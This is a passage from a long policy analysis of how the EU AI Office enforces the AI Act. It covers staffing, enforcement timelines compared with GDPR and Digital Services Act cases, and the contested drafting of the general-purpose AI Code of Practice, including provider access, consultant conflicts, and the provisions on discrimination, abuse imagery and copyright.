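These doubts have not stopped the Commission from asking questions. At the end of July, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, told Soares that Europe had been silent about the attack. That was fair at the time, but the Commission sent its first requests for information within weeks. By late November, according to a Rapporteur article that Uuk summarises, it had followed up by asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports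 that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

More officials would help establish facts such as which version of Sol took part and whether its provider had already released it. Good lawyers could also find the strongest argument for applying Article 55. But if a court still decided that the Act does not cover models a company keeps to itself, only the EU's legislators could extend it to cover them.

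### Working methods

Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament who called the Office understaffed in 2024, told Politico in the autumn of 2026 that the Commission's whole way of working was unsuited to such fast changes, according to Key4biz's *AI, fuoco amico su von der Leyen*. Uuk reports that he also said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Voss belongs to the same party as von der Leyen, so he has less reason than an opponent to exaggerate. He had also asked for more than 200 staff, so he doesn't treat better methods as a substitute for more resources.

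The Office's response to the summer's incidents partly supports his complaint. The attack took place in July, the first requests went out in late August, and Arab 48 reported on 11 October that the Commission was still reviewing the replies. In November it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. Nobody outside the Commission can tell how much of this time officials spent reading thousands of pages and how much waiting for colleagues or companies.

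Suppose, for example, that officials need ten working days to analyse a provider's answers and then wait 30 days for other departments to approve the next step. Doubling the number of analysts might cut the total from 40 days to 35, while halving the approval time would cut it to 25 at almost no cost.

The Office also prefers to start with informal talks. Companies may speak more openly in them than in a formal answer that their lawyers have checked, and the two sides can settle small problems quickly. Mätzler, who represents model providers, describes supervision before August 2026 as "very cooperative". WSGR Data Advisor reports that the talks will continue and may intensify now that the Office has formal powers. But a provider can also use repeated meetings to gain time. A fixed date after which officials must either close the matter or send a formal request would limit such delays without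 requiring new staff.

Christoph also suggests that the Office ask every signatory to show how it keeps its commitments under the Code, without waiting for an incident. Officials would then find gaps before companies came to treat them as normal. Because they would have more to read, this would work best with more staff.

AI agents may strain the division of work between the Office and national authorities even if the Office becomes larger and quicker. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this split could delay intervention, and that occasional checks are a poor way to supervise systems that act on their own for long periods. With the Dutch firm's customer-service assistant, for example, the Dutch authorities and the Office might each reasonably wait for the other to investigate the data leak.

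### The record of data protection and the Digital Services Act

Two older EU laws show how long cases against large technology companies can take. National authorities enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The Commission enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, whose duties began to apply in August 2023.

| Case | Start | Fine | Time taken |
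|---|---|---|---|
| France against Google (GDPR) | May 2018 | €50 million, January 2019 | About 8 months |
| Ireland against Twitter (GDPR) | January 2019 | €450,000, December 2020 | About 23 months |
| Ireland against WhatsApp (GDPR) | December 2018 | €225 million, September 2021 | About 33 months |
| Commission against X (Digital Services Act) | December 2023 | €120 million, December 2025 | About 24 months |

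Ireland supervised most of the large American technology companies under the GDPR because they had their European headquarters there. The Irish authority had about 110 staff at the end of 2018, while the French authority had about 200. Christoph notes that critics have accused some national authorities of having too few resources and applying the law inconsistently. The staffing figures are consistent with that criticism, but they do not prove that more staff would have made the Irish cases as fast as the French case.

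Procedure explains part of the difference. France could decide the Google case alone because Google's Irish office did not yet have control over the data processing in question. Ireland had to show its draft decisions to other national authorities, which could object, and in the WhatsApp case they did. The Irish authority had proposed a fine of €30–50 million, but the European Data Protection Board made it raise the amount. The final fine was at least four and a half times as high as the proposed one, and Ireland did not need more investigators to impose it. The AI Office avoids this kind of dispute, as Christoph points out, because the Commission fines model providers directly.

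The Commission's larger team for the Digital Services Act opened its first case, against X, within four months of the duties beginning to apply, and cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta followed. The first fine came only after 28 months, so a large team does not guarantee fast fines.

But fines are a poor measure of that team's work. In April 2024 it opened a case about TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos, and by August TikTok had made a binding promise to withdraw the rewards from the EU. Christoph argues that platforms began to take their duties more seriously when they saw the Commission requesting information and publishing preliminary findings. The team can still open cases quickly. In January 2026 it began investigating X over sexual images generated by its AI tool Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under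 the microscope* (2026).

At the same pace, the AI Office would open its first formal case in December 2026 and the Commission would impose its first fine in December 2028. The lack of a fine after four months is therefore not evidence that the Office is understaffed or that the Commission is afraid of the US government. It would be more worrying if the Office had still not evaluated a model or opened a case by the summer of 2027.

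### The case against a larger Office

More officials can mean more work for the companies they supervise. If the Office judges its staff by how many requests they send, a larger Office could ask for documents it does not need and take engineers away from safety work. Some critics think the law itself is the problem. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* quotes Gabriele Mazzini, the principal author of the first draft, who said that alarmism and time pressure do not produce solid laws. If he is right about the AI Act, hiring more officials would lead to more thorough enforcement of flawed rules.

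CeSIA replies that the obligations affect only a handful of leading providers and impose nothing on users. That is true of the safety rules, but the documentation and copyright duties cover many more companies, more than 30 of which received requests in August. Small providers have fewer people to answer such requests. Still, the burden depends at least as much on the quality of the questions as on the number of officials, because an experienced tester can ask for three test logs where a less experienced one might ask for everything.

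A larger Office could also duplicate work that others already do well. The UK government gave its AI Security Institute another £120 million in its 2026 Budget, according to another *Tech-law round-up* from the Society for Computers & Law. The Office would waste money by developing its own version of every British test. But it needs people who can repeat a test and defend the result against a provider, because the institute has no power to enforce EU law. The risk of duplication is a reason to hire fewer researchers, but it has little bearing on how many investigators the Office needs.

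The most sensible objection is that the Commission should wait for evidence before expanding the Office. The Office has had its powers for only a few months, and nobody has published how long its tasks take. Some gaps have also been filled without a large expansion. Mätzler reports that the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser, a post that was vacant for much of 2025.

But hiring is so slow that if the Commission waits until after a serious incident in March to decide it needs testers, they may not start until the following year. It would be better to recruit people with the scarcest skills now, and to decide on the rest once the Office can show how much time its first cases took.

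### Which risks come first

A small Office cannot examine every risk in equal depth, and civil society groups disagree about where it should start. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology's European branch, a digital rights organisation, warned in Dagens PS against spending all enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control. She wants the Commission to consider the full range of risks instead of following the headlines. The members of the Advisory Forum elected her one of its two chairs in November 2026, so the Office is likely to hear this argument again.

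Touzet told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. She suggested that it might start with cyber risks, but said that officials should not ignore biological risks or loss of control just because no visible "warning shot" has occurred.

Touzet wants to limit how many companies the Office examines, while Lázaro Cabrera does not want it to limit how many risks it examines. The Office could satisfy both by examining five leading providers on cyberattacks, biological weapons, manipulation and fundamental rights, and giving smaller companies a lighter check. The two positions conflict when the Office has to choose which major evaluation to run next. If officials have time for eight in a year and spend seven on cyberattacks and loss of control, they have one left for all other risks.

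More money would make this choice easier, but only if the Office hired for a range of skills. A cybersecurity expert cannot readily switch to investigating discrimination or electoral manipulation. If the Commission recruits mainly in response to the summer's attacks, the Office will still have the same priorities in 2030, because its staff will know how to investigate those problems and not others.

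### What each explanation predicts

The rival explanations lead to different expectations about what would happen if the Office grew.

| Main obstacle | What more staff would change | What else to expect | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few skilled staff | More evaluations, sharper questions and stronger cases | Work piles up even when the Commission wants to act | A small safety unit and slow recruitment, but no published figures on unfinished work |
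| Lack of political will | More finished investigations, but few penalties | Action increases when American pressure eases | Trump's threats and fears about competitiveness, but also the fine on Google |
| Limits of the law | Better knowledge of incidents, but no penalties for conduct outside the Act | Cases about released models go ahead, while those about internal models stall | Disagreement over the Hugging Face breach, with no ruling yet |
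| Slow working methods | More cases, each still slow | Long gaps between steps, even in simple cases | Three months between the first requests and the reported follow-up |

If enforcement improves in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the cause was more resources or a less timid Commission, because both changes could happen in the same period. The Office's new staff will begin work in the coming year. The Democrats also won both chambers of the US Congress in November 2026, and EU officials hope that a weaker Trump will be easier to deal with, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises.

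The details of individual cases will be more informative. If the Office finds a serious breach, documents it well and then does nothing for a year, a shortage of testers is unlikely to be the reason. If it drops a case because nobody could reproduce a test result, the Commission should hire more testers.

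## How the code was drafted and what access civil society had

Commission staff will judge most of the leading providers against the Code, so its drafters decided in advance much of what officials can ask for. The independent experts who wrote the Code accepted comments from all participants, but they also met model providers in separate workshops. Most complaints about the process concern this extra access.

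### What the law says about taking part

Article 56 of the AI Act, in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets the AI Office invite model providers and national authorities "to participate in the drawing-up of codes of practice", while civil society, industry and others only "may support the process". The explanatory *Recital 116*, in Mishcon de Reya's version, likewise provides only that the Office "could, where appropriate, consult" civil society.

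Neither passage gives anyone a right to take part, so the Office could lawfully have drawn up a code with only providers and national authorities. Gardhouse and colleagues reasonably read the article as giving providers the leading role and everyone else a supporting one. The supporting group includes "industry", so a European software company that builds on someone else's model had the same formal position as a digital rights group.

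The Act also does not say what "support" means in practice, including who may see a draft, speak at a meeting or talk to the drafters in private, so the Office decided all of that itself. Laura Caroli writes in *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, that the Office first leaned towards a closed process and opened it up before drafting began, but only after public and political pressure.

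### From the call for participants to the final text

The Office began the drafting process on 30 July 2024 with a call for participants and a written consultation. The European Commission gave organisations and independent experts until 25 August to apply, which was less than four weeks and during the summer holidays. Coulter reported for Reuters that Access Now, the Future of Life Institute and Mozilla were among the non-profits that applied. The consultation ran until 18 September and brought in almost 430 submissions, on which the experts based their first draft.

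Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening plenary on 30 September, according to the Commission's press release, *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Providers and other participants already disagreed at that point, as CADE's *EU GPAI Code of Practice drafting sparks disagreements* reports. Participants then joined one or more of four working groups, all of which met online:

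- transparency and copyright;
- identifying and assessing systemic risks;
- technical measures against those risks;
- risk management and governance inside companies.

The Office appointed the 13 chairs and vice-chairs of these groups from independent experts who had applied. Some worked in the United States, Canada or the UK. They had to turn the submissions into a single text, and the call for participants did not mention any vote on the wording. A rights group therefore had to persuade the chairs, even if most other participants agreed with it.

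The timeline in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a web page from March 2025, and Caroli's analysis give the following dates for each round:

| Draft | Published | Working groups | Provider workshops |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 November 2024 | 18–22 November | First workshop on 23 October, before the draft |
| Second | 19 December 2024 | Week of 13 January 2025 | Week of 20 January |
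| Third | 11 March 2025 | Week of 17 March | Week of 24 March |

Providers had their own workshops with the chairs, which reached a fourth round in March, and could also attend the working groups, which met three times. A company therefore had seven rounds of meetings with the chairs, while a rights group had three, plus one late workshop for civil society. Providers also spoke to the chairs before a draft existed, and it is easier to influence what goes into a text than to get something removed once the chairs have defended it in public.

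Member-state governments had their own access to the chairs through the AI Board, whose subgroup on general-purpose models met them between drafts. Companies also used this channel. Kroet (2025) reported in the Euronews article *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that Microsoft and Google sent governments papers with their objections, and that the United States' mission to the EU wrote directly to the Commission to object to the Code.

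The chairs published the final text on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted then that the Commission and the member states had yet to endorse it. They later endorsed the text as a whole, and civil society had no formal part in that decision.

### What a small organisation could do at each stage

The most detailed account of the meetings is *Coded for Privileged Access*, which Corporate Europe Observatory published in April 2025 with the German organisation LobbyControl. Both groups campaign against corporate influence on politics. The report relies partly on unnamed sources, so it needs more caution than an official record. But its account of how the meetings worked mostly quotes named participants, and the Commission did not dispute those details in its general denial.

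Participants received the first draft on 14 November and had until 28 November to comment. The working groups met in the week between. A policy officer who was the only person at a children's rights group following the Code, for example, would have had two weeks to read the draft, attend any meetings and write her comments alongside her other work.

According to Corporate Europe Observatory, participants in meetings on the code submitted questions in advance through Slido, an online tool that let others vote on them. The AI Office normally took the ten questions with the most votes. Participants could not unmute themselves, and there was no chat. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a freedom of expression organisation, said that they could otherwise react only with emojis.

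The Office describes the process more favourably, saying that participants could comment during each meeting or in writing within two weeks. Both accounts can be true, because some people did get speaking slots. But the deadline to apply for a slot sometimes passed before the Office had sent out the document under discussion, so participants had to apply without having read it.

Most people in an online meeting of hundreds have to stay muted, so voting is a reasonable way to choose which questions get asked. It works much less well for people who do not know who else is attending. To get a question about child sexual abuse material into the top ten, the policy officer needs allies to vote for it. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of individual participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards.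 Unnamed sources also told the two campaign groups that the Office sometimes avoided controversial questions, in which case even a well-organised vote would not have helped.

That left written comments as the main way to influence the text. A good comment can have more influence than two minutes of speaking time, since its writer can propose exact wording and cite evidence. In their introduction to the third draft, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs called the three rounds of feedback "insightful and instructive". They referred to "hundreds of participants", which is probably closer to the number who did much of the work than the thousand in the Commission's press releases.

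The number of feedback forms in the Commission's files fell from about 354 on the first draft to 229 general forms on the second and 158 on the third. The working group on risk assessment had a separate form in the later rounds, so some comments may have moved there. Even so, it seems that many participants could not keep up or no longer thought it worth the effort.

The timetable probably made it harder for civil society to contribute. The second draft came out six days before Christmas, and the working groups met again from 13 January. The European Writers' Council complained to Henna Virkkunen about a "rushed procedure". The European Commission gave participants 19 days, until 30 March, to comment on the third draft.

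Corporate Europe Observatory also goes too far in saying that the third draft arrived nearly a month late without any communication from the Office. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* reports that the Commission had issued a new timeline, which postponed the draft by a month or more from the week of 17 February and included the chairs' reason for the delay. But the draft appeared on 11 March, slightly earlier than the new timeline implied, so participants may well have had no warning of the actual day.

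Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop of their own and got one after the third draft. Van der Geest said the organisers told them only minor changes were still possible. By the spring, the groups could realistically argue only about how the Code described risks, whereas a workshop in October, when providers had their first, would have let them argue about which risks it should cover.

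Reporters Without Borders left the process. Others considered leaving but feared that the text would become weaker without them. One unnamed representative told the two campaign groups that civil society lent the Code its approval by staying, but would give up what little influence it had if it left. Both fears were reasonable, and the procedure included nothing to resolve the dilemma, such as a right to attach a dissenting opinion to the final text.

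### How both sides could claim to be outnumbered

In a meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. Civil society groups said that industry had drowned them out, and there were figures to support both claims.

According to Caroli, model providers made up 4% of those at the opening plenary and industry 21%, while academics and individual experts made up more than two-thirds. By contrast, the European Partnership for Democracy, a network of pro-democracy organisations, says in its statement *Democracy and Electoral Processes* that only 11% of participants represented civil society and nearly half came from industry. The statement cites no source for these figures.

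These shares cannot refer to the same total, since two-thirds and nearly half add up to more than 100%. One probably counts people and the other organisations. The figure of almost 1,000 in the European Commission's *AI Office received strong interest for participation* (2024) covers "organisations and individuals". Corporate Europe Observatory says the Office approved nearly 400 organisations. If industry's 21% of 1,000 participants were all organisations, there would be about 210 of them, roughly half of 400. Civil society's 11% of 400 would be about 44 organisations.

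Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the reported list for the provider workshops, so there were probably just over 30 providers in total. Civil society organisations would therefore slightly outnumber model providers, with both groups small compared with the academics and the rest of industry. Google was right about the head count, as were the groups that said business had far more seats than they did.

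But the number of participants is a poor measure of influence in a process without votes. If 1,000 participants were split evenly among four working groups and each group met for two hours, an equal share of the speaking time would be 29 seconds per person. In a two-hour workshop with 33 companies, each company would have more than three and a half minutes, over seven times as long. The companies would also have the chairs' full attention for a conversation about their own problems, which matters more than the extra minutes.

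Staff time may matter even more. If our policy officer can spare two days a week, she has four working days to read the first draft, attend the meetings and write her comments. A company with five people working full time on the Code has 50 working days in the same period. It can assign a lawyer to the copyright chapter and an engineer to model evaluation, while she has to leave a chapter out. These numbers are invented, but Corporate Europe Observatory reports that civil society organisations often relied on one or two people throughout the process. An unnamed source at a non-profit claimed that the big technology companies have more policy staff than all civil society organisations combined. That claim can't be checked as stated, but the difference in resources is certainly large.

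Many academics work on AI safety or fundamental rights and may have made the same points as civil society groups, while others do research with company funding. Because academics made up a large share of participants, providers faced plenty of informed criticism, but this did not guarantee that anyone spoke for children, consumers or people affected by automated decisions.

### The dispute over the provider workshops

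The Commission announced the workshops publicly. According to its *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the chairs would lead the discussion and ask questions, for instance about providers' consultation responses. The Chatham House rule applied, so participants could repeat what they heard but not say who had said it. The Office promised to share summary minutes with everyone in the plenary.

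There are three main reasons for holding such meetings: providers have to carry out the Code, they know how their models work, and the Code would be of little use if none of them signed it. Yann Padova and Sebastian Thess, two lawyers writing for IAPP in November 2024, argued that the Office should have given providers an even larger role, because the Act distinguishes between participating and supporting. They also found the group of chairs too academic and warned that other participants might "hijack the process". A few months earlier, as IAPP reported, Padova and Thess had written recommendations on the Code in a report commissioned by the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a lobby group for technology companies.

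Even so, the technical argument is good. A drafter might want providers to repeat every safety test after each change to a model. An engineer can explain that some companies make small changes every day and the tests take three weeks. Without that conversation, the Code could contain a duty nobody can fulfil, and providers would ignore it or refuse to sign the Code. Some companies will also speak more frankly about weaknesses in their safeguards when competitors' customers and journalists are not listening.

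But the same engineer has a reason to exaggerate. If she says a test would take three months when it would take three weeks, only someone who knows the field can contradict her. The chairs included leading scientists, who could often do this. An independent evaluator or a safety organisation with testing experience could have helped them, but neither was present.

Minutes would have reduced this problem by letting other participants answer the providers' claims in writing. Anonymous sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Office did not distribute the promised minutes of the provider workshops. Because the sources are anonymous, this claim is less certain than the account of the Slido sessions. If it is true, it is the most damaging point against the workshops, because the Office had offered the minutes as the safeguard that made closed meetings acceptable.

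The Commission's public defence was weak. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told Kroet that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels". The second claim contradicts the Commission's own call for participants, which offered providers workshops "in addition to their Plenary participation". The Commission would have been more convincing if it had said that providers had an extra channel and explained why they needed it.

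Views within civil society differed on this. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain told Corporate Europe Observatory that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise in which the Office included civil society, although the Act did not require it, and gave providers direct access in return. *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), from the British policy institute Chatham House, reports that some groups praised how inclusive the process was but struggled with its pace and the technical knowledge it required. Access to the provider workshops would have solved only part of the problem for these groups, because a consumer organisation with no one who understands model evaluations gains little from more discussion of them.

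Caroli predicted in November 2024 that the "true, unfiltered interactions" would happen in the provider workshops, which could make the other meetings less relevant. Whether she was right depends on what changed between the drafts. The separate meetings with providers were defensible on procedure alone, but the Office should not have waited until the third draft to offer civil society separate meetings of its own.

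### The signature as a bargaining chip

The Code is voluntary, so providers could threaten not to sign it. This gave them a stronger advantage than any meeting did, and no other group had it. Meta announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be a joke without the providers' signatures, so the drafters had to give companies enough to get them to sign. According to the call for participants, providers would have time at the closing plenary to say whether they expected to use the Code.

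Paul Nemitz, a former director at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society argue that the Commission had more power than it used. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025), they point out that providers must comply with the Act even if they refuse to sign the Code. The Commission could also have approved the Code without their signatures, or issued its own common rules if there was no adequate code.

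They are right about the law, but those options were harder to use than they suggest. Writing common rules would have required much of the expertise that the Office had just borrowed from 13 outside experts, and if most large providers had refused to sign, the Office would have had more checks to carry out. A better-staffed Office could have responded to the threat more calmly, because it would have had a realistic alternative to the Code.

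The third draft was the last one the chairs published for comment. Written feedback ended on 30 March, and the code was published on 10 July. Nemitz and Oueslati make the more serious accusation that, between those dates, the Commission held bilateral meetings with a few leading American companies and gave them exclusive access to the latest version of the text.

If that happened, it was a much greater privilege than the workshops. Everyone knew about the workshops and could comment on the draft that followed. A company with exclusive access to a late draft can ask for changes to a sentence that nobody else has read, and other participants find out only when it is too late to object. But Nemitz and Oueslati do not name the companies or their source. Gardhouse and colleagues mention the same concern about privileged access in 2026, but Oueslati is one of the three co-authors, so this is hardly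 independent confirmation.

Chatham House suggested that the Office and the chairs publish a report on how they designed the process, including which meetings should be open and how to deal with lobbying by very powerful companies. Such a report would be the obvious way to settle whether a few companies saw the text early. A list of meetings after 30 March, with dates, participants and the version of the text discussed, would fill a page or two.

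### The complaint about the consultants

The Office also contracted a group made up of the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, to help with the organisation. According to insiders who spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory, the group managed contacts with participants, prepared meetings, collected questions and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafting.

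All three had ties to companies that the Code would cover:

- Wavestone helped French companies to adopt Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot, and received a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024, while it was working for the AI Office.
- Intellera has belonged since April 2024 to the consultancy Accenture, which describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia.
- CEPS had Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, who pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year.

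On 4 June 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports the two groups as saying that the Commission had not answered their follow-up questions. According to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, they argued that the Commission should have rejected Wavestone and Intellera because both had a direct commercial interest in rules on general-purpose AI. The Commission's tender had excluded bidders whose conflicting interests might harm their work.

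How serious the conflict was depends on what the consultants did. Summarising several hundred comments gives a consultant more influence over the text than sending out invitations, because the person who writes the summary decides which objections look widespread and which look marginal. She could favour her usual clients without meaning to, simply because she finds their arguments easier to follow. Padova and Thess had accepted consultants for administrative work but objected to letting them screen participants' input and draw conclusions from it.

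There is no public evidence that the consultants distorted a summary or changed a clause. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the two groups consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they may be a political problem. He wanted to know whether the consultants had declared the ties and how the Commission had judged them. Wavestone declined to describe its tasks, citing its customers' privacy, and the other two consultants did not reply.

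Earlier complaints of this kind had varied outcomes. In 2020, the Ombudsman examined a policy contract between the Commission and the asset manager BlackRock. She found no maladministration, Agence Europe reports, but considered the rules too vague for officials to recognise most conflicts of interest. The Commission later cancelled a contract for a study on merger policy while the Ombudsman was still investigating it, because people might have seen the result as biased (European Ombudsman, 2023).

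No outcome of the complaint about the Code is publicly known. The latest 20 cases listed in the European Ombudsman's *Search inquiries*, which run from July 2025 to October 2026, include none about the three consultants. In the spring of 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, mentioned three ongoing inquiries into AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. They dealt with technical standards, the use of AI by experts who assess funding bids, and possible gaps between the AI Act and the Code. The last inquiry is separate from the complaint about the consultants. It began with a complaint from a member of the European Parliament about the Code's content, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*.

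Anjinho may have declined to open an inquiry, or closed the matter without publishing a decision. Neither outcome would show that the Commission had checked the consultants properly. Even a quick decision in the complainants' favour would have come too late to change who summarised the comments, because the last round of written feedback had ended more than two months before they complained.

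## What civil society's participation changed in the code

Providers had better access to the chairs than civil society did, and the two sides fought over several clauses. Successive drafts dropped the duty to treat discrimination as a systemic risk, which rights groups had wanted, and restored only a general reference to fundamental rights. They kept the requirement for outside evaluation of the most capable models, with exceptions. Authors and publishers lost a required check on datasets that companies acquire from others but gained a firmer rule on piracy sites.

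The chairs set out their starting position in *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) and revised it five weeks later in *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024). The disputed provisions changed again in March and July 2025.

| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
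|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Compulsory systemic risk | Compulsory, but without deliberate misuse | Optional | Not compulsory; fundamental rights is a broad type of risk to consider |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Open question to participants | Providers must consider them | Optional | Not among the four compulsory risks |
| Datasets from third parties | Reasonable copyright due diligence | Due diligence, assurances and, if needed, sample checks | Reasonable efforts to learn whether crawlers obeyed robots.txt | Measure removed |
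| Piracy sites | Reasonable measures to exclude them | Reasonable measures to exclude well-known ones | Reasonable efforts not to crawl them | Crawlers must exclude them |
| Outside evaluation before release | Sufficient independent testing | Required if the model may add new risks or the provider lacks expertise | Limited to risks the provider has identified | Required, with exceptions |

### Discrimination and the list of systemic risks

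One of the six compulsory systemic risks in the first draft was "Large-scale illegal discrimination of individuals, communities, or societies". CDT (2024), the digital rights organisation where Laura Lázaro Cabrera works, wanted the chairs to drop "large-scale" and "illegal". It feared that providers would neglect discrimination against small minorities, and it pointed out that nobody knows exactly how anti-discrimination law applies to this technology.

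The chairs kept both words. In the second draft they also excluded intentional misuse, so a provider would not have had to consider, for example, the risk of a landlord setting up a model to reject tenants from one ethnic group.

The second draft also gave companies an argument for going further. The chairs linked manipulation to a model's "high-impact capabilities", the phrase in the Act's definition of systemic risk, but linked discrimination to "model propensities", or how a model tends to behave. Anyone who believed that a systemic risk must come from high-impact capabilities could now cite the chairs' own description to argue that discrimination didn't qualify.

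Google and Microsoft asked for discrimination to become an optional risk, and Corporate Europe Observatory found that they used identical words to request this in the papers they sent to EU governments. Meta called the whole second draft "regulatory overreach".

In the third draft, the chairs moved discrimination to an appendix of risks "for potential consideration", as Google and Microsoft wanted. A provider had to examine this risk only if the provider itself judged it to be reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

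Sixteen organisations and individuals protested against the change in a joint letter to Henna Virkkunen (5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning*) and answered three arguments for it.

- **Many companies already had safety frameworks, so building on these would make compliance easy.** The signatories replied that only one of the frameworks in question seriously tried to address human rights and child sexual abuse material.
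- **These harms arise in finished products, so the firms that build the products should deal with them.** The signatories replied that the Act gives model providers their own duty, whatever others must do. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that also signed, compared models to car engines, which regulators check once instead of testing every car built around them.
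- **A systemic risk must result from high-impact capabilities.** The signatories replied that the Act also covers models with an equivalent impact.

The argument about capabilities is the hardest to settle because the Act's definition of systemic risk gives support to both sides. The definition covers risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and even a crude program from 2010 can discriminate, but it also names harm to fundamental rights. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argues that such models amplify existing risks through their scale as well as through new capabilities. A biased model can carry its bias into thousands of recruitment programs, and so could harm far more applicants than a single biased program. That is a good reason to require the model's provider to at least check for bias.

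Others supported the signatories. On 25 March 2025 people who had negotiated the Act, including members of the European Parliament and the former Spanish presidency of the Council, wrote to Virkkunen to express "great concern" about the draft. CAIDP, an American AI policy research centre, called the downgrade "unacceptable". The European consumer organisation BEUC also made the risk list one of the two main subjects of its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025).

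*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the final safety chapter, partly reversed the earlier change. Discrimination is not one of the four risks that every signatory must examine. But the European Partnership for Democracy notes that an appendix lists "risks to fundamental rights" and "risks to society as a whole" as types of risk. Providers start from these types when they look for other systemic risks in a model.

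Suppose a provider knows that recruitment firms will use its next model to rank job applicants. The second draft would have required it to analyse the risk of illegal discrimination and define a level it considered unacceptable. The third would have let it leave the subject out. The final Code requires it to consider fundamental rights but lets it conclude that the model poses no systemic risk of this kind. The AI Office can then challenge the provider's reasoning, which is more than it could have done under the third draft, but it cannot simply point to a missing analysis.

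### Child sexual abuse material and intimate images

In the first draft, the chairs asked participants how the risk list should deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. This was probably the best moment for a children's rights group to influence the text, because the chairs had not yet taken a position.

The second draft listed both among "additional risks for consideration". Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 described this category as optional. Providers could indeed decide not to treat these risks as systemic, but signatories did "commit to considering" them. The third draft removed that commitment.

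In their joint letter, the groups called this a downgrade and urged Virkkunen to make sure that both risks were on the compulsory list. Neither had ever been on it, so the groups were mainly seeking a new protection, and they did not get it in the final Code either. A provider can still consider these risks under the broad types of risk, such as fundamental rights, but it has no duty to treat them as systemic.

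Legislators later took the stricter step of banning AI systems that generate such material, effective December 2026. The ban covers finished systems such as image generators, but a compulsory entry in the Code would have made providers examine the underlying model for this danger before other firms built products on it.

### Copyright

BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, told the Swedish government in a paper that copyright was the code's "make or break" chapter. A representative of an AI governance non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had also resisted outside evaluation, but far less than they resisted the copyright rules.

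The third draft changed what information a company had to look for about other people's datasets. The campaigners describe the change as "due diligence" becoming "reasonable efforts". This overstates the change in wording, because the second draft already asked only for "reasonable and proportionate efforts".

Under the second draft, a company that acquired a million scanned books for training would have had to ask the seller about the books' copyright status and whether the seller had lawful access to them, then judge whether the answers were plausible. If the answers were inadequate, it would have had to check random samples. Under the third draft, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains, the company only had to try to find out whether the crawlers (programs that collect web pages) that gathered the data had complied with robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the pages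 crawlers should leave alone. That check is useless for scanned books because scanning a book doesn't involve a crawler.

Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* cites lawyers who say the final Code dropped the measure on third-party data. They see this as a gap through which unlawful material can enter the training data.

Google and Microsoft had complained that the earlier measures would "reverse the burden of proof". The complaint has some merit, since a buyer cannot trace the history of every item in a very large dataset. But the second draft expressly did not require companies to check each work, and a company can question its supplier far more easily than a novelist can find out whether her book is in the data.

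Rights-holders did better on piracy sites. Rättighetsalliansen, a Swedish rights-holders' organisation, objected in *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft* that companies could scrape any pirate site that no court or authority had recognised as one. The final Code requires crawlers to exclude sites known for publishing works without permission, and IAPP reports that the EU will maintain a list of them. This rule is firmer than "reasonable efforts", but a new pirate site may operate for months before officials add it to the list.

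The rule on lawful access became narrower but easier to enforce. The second draft required signatories to make reasonable efforts to ensure they had lawful access to protected works. The third draft prohibited them from circumventing technical barriers such as paywalls, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2025). The final Code also contains this prohibition. An official can establish whether a crawler bypassed a paywall much more easily than whether a company's efforts were reasonable.

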